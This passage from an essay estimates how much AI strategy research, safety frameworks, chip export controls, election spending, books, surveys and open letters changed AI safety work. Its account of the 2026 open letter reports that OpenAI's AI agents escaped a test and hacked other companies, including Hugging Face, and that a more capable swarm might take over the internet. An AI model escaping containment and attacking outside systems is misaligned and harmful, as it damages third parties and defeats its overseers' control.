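| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 | 0.1 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 4.7 | 0.03 |

Atlas does badly in the model because it cost a lot per student and its students were many years from doing research. The model's builders also couldn't check their inputs with Atlas's organisers, who were too busy. They say most of their assumptions were second-hand and based on brief thought.

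A programme's value depends most on how relevant the topics people end up working on are, and two plausible views about relevance can change that value by a factor of 1,000. The yardstick, the scientist's year, also depends on relevance. The model counts it as 84 research years because it assumes ten times the average ability, a new topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and an old topic with no relevance at all. If the old topic had been half as relevant as trojans, the yardstick would fall by half and every number in the last column would double. So nobody can say whether a training programme beats direct work without first deciding which research matters, which is a question for strategy research.

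### Changing what people work on

If topics differ that much in value, moving a trained researcher to a more valuable topic could be worth more than recruiting a new researcher. It is also quicker, since the trained researcher already has a job and the skills. Forethought influenced Ethan Perez in this way.

There is clear evidence that researchers took up the problems listed in Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on technical AI safety. In early 2025 its staff decided that the field now needed money and people more than promising research topics, and released a detailed list of the directions they wanted to fund. Coefficient Giving says this helped it make over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million the year before.

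Not all of that was due to the list. Coefficient also had more money to offer and had sped up its approvals, and many applicants were probably working on the listed topics already. At $320,000 per person-year, $157 million pays for about 490 person-years. If the list redirected half of that money to work that was 5% more valuable, the gain is equivalent to about 12 person-years. That would be a good return on a document that took two people a year to write, but the 5% is a guess, and nobody has published what the applicants would have worked on otherwise.

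Money also gives researchers a reason to describe their existing plans in the funder's terms. A commenter on Bergal's essay complained that when someone points to a promising approach, people are surprisingly good at reinterpreting it to attract staff or investment. The commenter had therefore become reluctant to name promising approaches in public. A funder can guard against this by reading the resulting papers, but doing so for 200 grants takes a lot of time.

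Research agendas also spread through mentors. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, who then usually work on the mentor's kind of problem. Kidd calls mentors MATS's main client. A strategy researcher who changes one mentor's mind can therefore affect a new group of fellows every cohort, and one who advises MATS on which mentors to invite can affect far more. Some fellows continue the work afterwards. Timaeus, a research organisation founded by MATS alumni, grew out of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founder told MATS that something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year, which is T in the formula.

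In each of these cases the agenda came with money or with a person willing to teach it, but strategy papers usually have neither. Coefficient Giving, which lost several of its strategy researchers in 2025, says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a funding plan. It now wants to hire researchers who can turn such papers into funding plans.

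## How does it change company rules and law?

A rule can change the work of people who have never read the research behind it. Suppose a clause in a law requires ten AI companies to each keep 20 people testing models for dangerous abilities, and the law stays in force for five years. The clause redirects 1,000 person-years of work. If researchers and advocates spent ten person-years getting the law passed, the gross multiplier is 100. Unlike recruiters, they didn't have to persuade each of the 200 testers individually.

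A rule affects a lot of work (R), and it can last a long time (T) because repealing a law is also hard. The formula's other factors may be small. Some companies would have tested their models anyway, which lowers s. Staff who think a rule is pointless may satisfy its wording without making anything safer, which lowers g.

### From METR's proposal to company policies

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company states what it will do when its models become able to do particular dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by ARC Evals (now METR), set out the idea. It proposed that a company specify which abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

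Anthropic's first policy is dated September 19, 2023, a week before METR published the proposal, so the published text can't have caused it. But accounts of the preceding months are fairly good evidence that METR influenced the policy. METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, however, and might soon have written something similar without METR. If so, METR improved the policy and brought it forward, perhaps by months.

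Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging other companies to follow, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's came out in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and only days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. These deadlines may explain the spread of frameworks as much as Anthropic's example does. METR may also have influenced several of the companies directly.

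### How much work did Anthropic's policy cause?

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the most detailed account. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections than the last. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using the company's models to make chemical or biological weapons.

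To meet this standard, researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky says they prioritised this largely because of the policy. Other staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep running costs low, deal with complaints about false alarms, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that other companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same checks. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety rules.

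He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly set the goal. People objected when anyone endangered the goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. When people later proposed loosening the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to a public report.

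The policy redirected a lot of work, but it is less clear that the work went to the right place. Karnofsky is uncertain whether jailbreak resistance on these topics deserved all the effort it got. The policy also led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its models, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that this focus took attention away from many small, unglamorous security improvements.

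Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he helped invent these policies, works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. His account is more credible because he lists the policies' faults, but those faults are also arguments for the revision he was defending.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The strongest part of the original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 removed this promise in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also lists the protections it thinks the whole industry should adopt, without promising to adopt all of them on its own.

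Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either, so crossing a threshold did little to convince anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the higher safety levels seemed to require protections that no company could achieve alone. Karnofsky adds that the promise put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing it would have forced a very costly pause. He doesn't think their decisions were unreasonable.

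Some people regarded this as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had relied on the policy when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that a voluntary pause was never the main aim, and METR's 2023 text did suggest an exception for when less careful rivals press ahead. But supporters had promoted the policies in essays with titles like *RSPs are pauses done right*, so readers could reasonably expect a pause.

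OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. The clause lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

A strategy researcher should therefore expect a short T for the most demanding parts of a voluntary policy. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than two and a half years, without ever having paused. Its classifiers, which were hard to build but didn't require it to fall behind its competitors, have lasted longer.

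### From company policies to state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to provide frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

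Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and others like it helped inform both laws and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The laws' resemblance to these policies is good evidence for this, because both laws require a kind of document that no AI company had published before September 2023. It is weaker evidence that California and New York would have done nothing without the policies. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had already written a stronger AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Without company policies to copy, legislators might have passed a different law. The policies' effect would then be the difference between that law and the one that passed, which could be small or even negative.

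Karnofsky noticed in policy discussions that officials care a lot about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing the industry down. They find it much easier to require something that companies already do, so a company policy is a good route into law, but the law then adds less. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no legislation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. The laws can force a reluctant company to write a framework and make it harder for others to withdraw theirs. But SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did nothing to prevent that.

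### An estimate for safety frameworks

Nobody has published a count of the people who work on these frameworks, so the estimate below uses guesses. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over about three years.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at each company working to meet its framework | 10 | 50 |
| Total person-years | 90 | 450 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 20% | 60% |
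| Gain over what the staff would otherwise have done | 10% | 50% |
| Gain in person-years | 1.8 | 135 |
| Person-years spent developing and promoting the idea | 30 | 10 |
| Net multiplier | 0.06 | 13.5 |

Counting other companies' frameworks and the state laws would probably raise both results, but the estimate of the work put in may also be far too low. One commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that around 60% of AI safety talent and funding had moved into a plan built on testing models and getting companies to make commitments based on the results. If the field averaged 500 people over three years, 60% of their work would be 900 person-years, more than six times the gain in the high column.

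Others in the discussion thought this was exaggerated. Someone who hires for METR said only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. The critic replied with the names of 14 employees who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. Both could be right, since people can belong to a community for years without having a research job in it. It would also be unfair to attribute all 900 person-years to the frameworks, because tests of dangerous abilities are useful to governments and the public even if no company makes promises. But ten person-years is certainly too low if you count the evaluators whose work makes a framework usable.

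### The controls on advanced chips

Companies must comply with export controls whether or not they agree with the research. On October 7, 2022, the American government began requiring a hard-to-get licence to sell advanced chips to China. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, explains that this largely deprived China of the computing power it needs to train AI at scale. The rules also restricted the equipment for making such chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the rules the most expansive export control action in decades.

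Some AI strategy researchers had been arguing for controls like these for years. Many of them worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy helped launch in 2019 with a $55 million grant. Its researchers studied which countries and companies control each step of making a chip. A handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make machines that Chinese factories depend on, so a few governments acting together could cut off the supply. Carrick Flynn, who gave the early definition of AI strategy research, wrote a CSET brief in February 2020 that argued for tighter controls on semiconductor exports. CSET's Saif Khan published repeatedly on the same subject.

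Some of these people then joined the government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged Congress in September 2020 to support international controls on chip-making equipment. He also sat on a national commission that recommended that the US stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. He joined the White House in 2021 and left in mid-2022 to run the research organisation RAND. Khan became a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff in April 2021, a month after calling for chip controls in testimony to the Senate. Kevin Wolf, who had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department until 2017, joined CSET eight months before the new rules.

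The rules also look as if their designers used a map of the supply chain. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes them as blocking China's access to the chips, then to the software and machines for making chips, and then to the components for making those machines.

There are other plausible explanations. The American government had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips, and had pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. The text of the 2022 rules emphasises Chinese supercomputers that help to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and American defence officials didn't need AI strategists to make them worry about those. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had also said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. That went beyond the minimum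 lead of two generations that Matheny's commission had asked for.

### Papers or people?

The timing of the controls gives some evidence about whether papers or people had more influence. Anyone in government could read the main arguments by 2020, so if the papers were enough, the controls could have come any time after that. They came 18 months after Khan joined the National Security Council staff, which suggests that the people mattered more. But a new president had also taken office in January 2021, and relations with China were getting worse. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, points out that commentators had paid less attention to the timing of the controls than to their scope. Timing is essential for a multiplier because T depends on how long the government would have waited otherwise.

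The papers probably mattered mostly because they helped the people who wrote them. Khan became an expert on chips partly by writing about them, and his publications would have helped the White House recognize his expertise. CSET also kept supplying evidence from outside government. One of its reports found that China's military relied on American technology for its AI chips, which is the kind of fact an official needs when another department objects that controls will hurt American companies.

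An official can also argue in meetings that outsiders never hear about, and rewrite a draft the same afternoon. A researcher who wants this influence should therefore count the years in government as part of the effort it takes. They should also ask who would have had the job instead. If another candidate would have supported the same controls, most of the influence belongs to whoever wanted a supporter of those controls in the job.

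### What happened to the controls

The government tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. It added further controls in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May and then began to loosen the controls on China. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it announced it would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match. The strictest limits on chip sales therefore lasted only about three years, although they had the force of law.

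The value of the affected sales gives a rough idea of the controls' size. In 2022 Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. At that rate, the total would be $1.6 billion a year, enough to pay for 5,000 person-years of work at $320,000 each.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner the controls came because of CSET's papers and people | 1 month | 1 year |
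| Blocked sales, in person-years | 420 | 5,000 |
| Person-years of research and advocacy | 172 | 30 |
| Gross multiplier | 2.4 | 167 |

The low column charges CSET's entire $55 million grant to the chip controls, and the high column charges ten people for three years.

These person-years represent chips that China didn't get, not safety research. To match direct work, each person-year would have to do 41% as much good as a year of safety research in the low column, or 0.6% in the high column. A supporter of the controls could easily believe 0.6%, because slowing Chinese AI might give American companies time to be careful. But the companies might not use the time that way. The controls could also make the two countries more determined to race, and encourage China to build a chip industry that nobody else can restrict. If so, g is negative, and CSET's influence did harm.

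### When the other side spends money too

An industry can spend money to stop a rule that it expects to be costly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

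There were two main AI super PAC networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws like SB 53. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its millions to an affiliated non-profit on the condition that it not spend them on elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. That would pay for about 247 person-years of work.

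The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry defeated Bores but didn't gain an ally, and the pro-safety side spent enough to fund 47 person-years of work trying to elect one supporter of regulation over another.

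Much of this spending may have cancelled out. If the result depended only on the ratio between the two sides' budgets, halving both would have produced the same result and saved $11.6 million, or 36 person-years. But neither side could safely cut its budget alone.

After that primary, both networks became more cautious. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president had also withdrawn a $25 million donation to the network after OpenAI staff objected.

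A campaign group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group can back candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that AI groups have imitated. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. By an early count in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side, though most of that money came from crypto.

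Pro-safety groups had a better record. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that they "won big" and that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's money. But Democrats won in a landslide that had little to do with AI. Less than 0.5% of voters in a poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, so a group would have a good record simply because it had backed more Democrats.

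The better argument for the pro-safety spending is that it discouraged intimidation. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If nobody had defended Bores, other legislators might have concluded that writing an AI safety law would end their careers and that no one would help. Some may have drawn that conclusion anyway because he lost, but they also saw that the industry's opponents could outspend it.

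Suppose that pro-safety groups spent half of the $79 million, equivalent to about 123 person-years of work, trying to pass the law in this section's opening example. If half of the 1,000 person-years of testing under the law would have happened anyway, and the rest is as valuable as direct work, the law is worth 500 person-years. To break even, the campaign had to raise the law's chance of passing by about 25 percentage points, and it's hard to believe that it did so in an election that AI didn't decide.

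Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models, although the president would still have to sign it. If such a law were worth 5,000 person-years, the campaign would only have had to make it 2.5 percentage points more likely to break even. That is plausible, but the industry was spending money to make the law less likely. If the industry lowered the chance by as much as the pro-safety groups raised it, the two sides together spent 247 person-years without changing the chance. Even then, the chance would have been lower without the pro-safety groups.

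## What do books, surveys, forecasts and open letters change?

A book or an open letter can reach funders, recruits, company leaders and officials in the same week, so the amount of work it could influence (R in the formula) may be larger than for any other kind of strategy research. The other factors are much harder to estimate. Most readers never explain their later decisions, and many read the text because they already agreed with it. The author also can't control how readers act on the argument. A grantmaker who reads that AI could be dangerous may fund safety research, while an entrepreneur who reads the same claim may start an AI company.

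To test whether a text caused a decision, you can ask the decision-makers what changed their minds, though they may misremember or name whatever sounds best. You can also check the timing, because a text can't have caused a decision that came before it. And you can look for other pressures that might have led to the same decision anyway.

### Superintelligence and Musk's $10 million

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be extremely hard to control, and that we might get only one chance to give it the right goals. In January 2015 a new non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Ten days after it ended, Elon Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million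 for research on keeping AI beneficial.

Musk had recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, but he was worried about AI before it came out. That June he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind, a London AI company, partly to keep an eye on the technology. The book therefore can't have started his concern, though it may have strengthened it. The conference is more likely to have prompted the gift, since its organisers received the money so soon afterwards.

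The $10 million was worth about 31 person-years of work. If the book took five person-years and the conference one (both guesses), the gross multiplier is about 5. If there was an even chance that Musk would have funded similar work anyway, the multiplier drops to 2.6. The money probably added to the field's total funding, because hardly anyone else was paying for this research. About 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 in the first round. It also gave $1.5 million to a strategy research centre under Bostrom.

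The effect on Open Philanthropy could be larger, since the book and the conference both helped to change Karnofsky's mind. If they brought the whole growth of Open Philanthropy's AI grants forward by one month, the gain by 2025 was a month of grants at $400 million a year, or about 104 person-years. They very likely had some effect, but the one-month figure is a guess.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

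Sam Altman also read *Superintelligence*. In a blog post in February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December.

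Altman later gave more credit to Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI long before Bostrom's book. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but it fits what else we know, including that DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference Yudkowsky helped start.

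There were other reasons to found OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, six months before Bostrom's book came out, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. Someone would probably have set up a rival to Google eventually. But Google's lead was frightening only if you thought AI would become enormously powerful, and few people outside Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles were arguing that at the time. The warnings probably contributed to OpenAI's founding, but it is much less clear that the book was necessary for it.

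OpenAI then probably sped up AI development. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed other companies to launch products and spend more. However, Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and Google already had unreleased chatbots of its own. OpenAI may have brought today's models forward by a year or two, but a decade seems implausible.

The amount of safety work lost depends on which year you think was lost. If safety researchers have one year fewer at the end, when more than 1,000 people work in the field, the loss is more than 1,000 person-years. The book and the conference would then have cancelled the 31 person-years from Musk's gift if they had sped AI up by just 11 days. But most people joined the field because AI was advancing, so faster progress also made the field grow sooner. In that case the lost year came from the early period,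 when perhaps 50 people were working on safety, and cancelling the gift would take about seven months of acceleration.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the second view some support. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His company was racing at the time, so he has an obvious reason to think this, but the argument is good. It makes the early acceleration look less harmful, though still harmful, since governments also lost time to prepare.

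OpenAI's founding had benefits as well. Its staff helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, and some of them left to found Anthropic. Whether Anthropic counts as a benefit or a further harm depends on whether you think it has made the industry more careful or mainly added another competitor. So we can be fairly confident that these warnings had a large effect, but we don't know whether it was good overall.

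### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can change decisions by correcting people's beliefs about what experts think. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. The team emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016 (a 21% response rate), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%).

TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024) calls the 2023 survey the largest of its kind. Grace's team asked respondents when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, such as building a website that processes payments, and how worried they were about 11 bad scenarios. Most respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

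The most prominent use of the surveys may have been a *New York Times* essay in March 2023 by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They wrote that over 700 researchers had been surveyed, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. This overstated the evidence. Grace's team had asked different people different questions, and only 162 answered the one with a median of 10%, which was about humans failing to control AI. When the question didn't mention control, the median was 5%.

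The answers about timing depend even more on the wording. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Advocates of urgent action and their opponents can therefore cite the same survey for different dates. Someone who relies on either date without considering the wording may plan worse than they did before reading the survey.

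Grace told TIME that without the surveys people might have been "more wrong about what AI researchers think", because the loudest researchers on Twitter give quite a different picture. That seems right. In 2023 it was still common to dismiss extinction as a worry of people who knew nothing about AI, and the surveys made that harder to do, even though worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

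No funder or legislature has publicly named one of these surveys as the reason for a particular decision. If the three surveys took five person-years in total and the field has 1,000 people, they would break even by making one year of the field's work 0.5% more valuable. That could easily have happened, but nobody could have noticed it. The surveys also make other texts more effective, since the essay in the *Times* would have been weaker without a number to cite.

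### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The companies race ahead in one ending and slow down in the other. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, reports about a million unique visitors to the website and roughly 35 tabletop exercises, in which participants play roles such as the American president or the head of an AI company.

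The most famous reported reader was the American vice president, J. D. Vance. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Futures Project*, he reportedly read the scenario and referred to its warnings when discussing international coordination on AI. But when the *Times* asked him in May 2025 whether America might have to pause, he said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on regardless. The scenario could support either conclusion, since in it China steals an American model and stays close behind. So a strategy text reached the White House, but Vance is not known to have decided anything differently because of it.

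The documented changes are much smaller:

- Two people told the group that a tabletop exercise had led them to change career path. With 8 to 14 players in each exercise, that is about one participant in 140 to 245. The exercises last about four hours, so they used roughly one person-year of the players' time. If both people moved into useful safety work, this was probably worthwhile.
- A $30,000 grant paid for explaining similar scenarios to officials in the European Union. *AI Futures Project*, a wiki page that reproduces the grant announcement, quotes the funder as "encouraged by the reception" of *AI 2027* in the United States. The funder, Scott Alexander, had helped to write the scenario, so he was hardly a neutral judge. The grant pays for about five weeks of work.
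- The group itself received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors by September 2025. Several small donors mentioned the scenario. Neel Nanda, who made what he called a token donation, wrote that it had made him more aware of questions such as whether an AI would try to align its successor.

The $4.49 million is worth about 14 person-years of work. If the scenario took four person-years to write, its gross multiplier on this money is 3.5. Much of the money might have gone to other safety groups instead, and if this group used it 25% better than they would have, the net multiplier is about 0.9. Both figures leave out people who read the scenario and quietly changed their plans. Those changes could easily matter more than the money, but the group has no way to count them.

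Lifland and Kokotajlo have since kept checking their AI 2027 forecasts in public. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the dates.

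METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of this. All of them now expect that a company will probably be able to replace its whole research staff with AI in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

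This update came too late to have caused company leaders' September calls for a slowdown. It also results largely from METR's report, so METR should share the credit for anything the update changes. Like Cotra's report, the update may change little for funders already preparing for AI to arrive early, so its main effect will probably be on people who had relaxed when the scenario seemed to be running late.

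### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

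Six weeks later, four company leaders called for the same thing. On the morning of September 12, Amodei published his essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman at 12:30 and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis at seven in the evening. The leaders were already moving in this direction before the letter appeared, so the timing doesn't show that the letter worked.

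| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow AI development |
| Mid-July | Hassabis proposes an American-led body that could slow the industry |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| July 28 | Employees publish the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it |
| July 29 | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow down with White House officials |
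| September 12 | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse a slower pace |

Anthropic's June statement, described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), came almost eight weeks before the letter. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, dates Hassabis's proposal to two weeks before the letter. The leaders also had some influence on the letter. Amodei signed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

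Amodei's essay gives two reasons for his change of view. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei links to METR's investigation of the incident, published in late August. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The letter is not among his reasons, so by his own account the accident and the research explaining it did more to persuade him than the letter's 1,200 signatures. He did use the letter's title for his essay and link to the letter when he set out his plan.

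There was also political pressure in the same direction. The midterm elections were 51 days off, data centres were unpopular, and some legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

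The letter may have made the leaders' concern easier to act on, even though it did not cause that concern. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. If that were strictly true, the letter would achieve little without a government to enforce a deal, because a company that learned its rivals wanted to slow down would only be more tempted to race. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did too, it mainly needs to know what the others want. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

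The list of signatories was good evidence of what people in the industry believed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are small, but the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the idea the same day, so the letter also showed how far a company's scientists and its head could disagree.

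In March 2023 an earlier letter, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading company paused, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later. Huxiu says the 2026 letter fared better because it came from people building the models and asked for less, whereas outsiders led the 2023 effort. But by 2026 the models had also become far more capable and had just broken into other companies' systems, so we can't tell how much the letter's authorship and smaller request helped.

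Amodei's essay also owed its influence to his position running Anthropic. It has the best evidence of any text here for an immediate effect. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it, naming either him or the essay. A strategy researcher who published the same 3,800 words would not have had replies from three rival companies that quickly. The essay may have taken him only a week or two to write, but the work behind its influence has to include the years it took to reach that position.

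The letter took about 2.5 person-years of work, if its organisers spent one person-year on it and each of its 1,224 signatories spent two hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 26,000 employees between them. Suppose 1% of these employees eventually move to safety work, that their old work was worth as much as direct work elsewhere, and that their safety work is worth 50% more. The letter would then make up for the time spent on it if it brought their move forward by one week.

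A week is plausible, but nobody has shown that the move is happening. The clearest change so far is Anthropic's promise in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Amodei said would let others verify a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. If Congress adopts them, the letter will arguably have contributed, but less than METR, voters and a swarm of badly behaved AI agents did.

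## How often do research and advocacy succeed?

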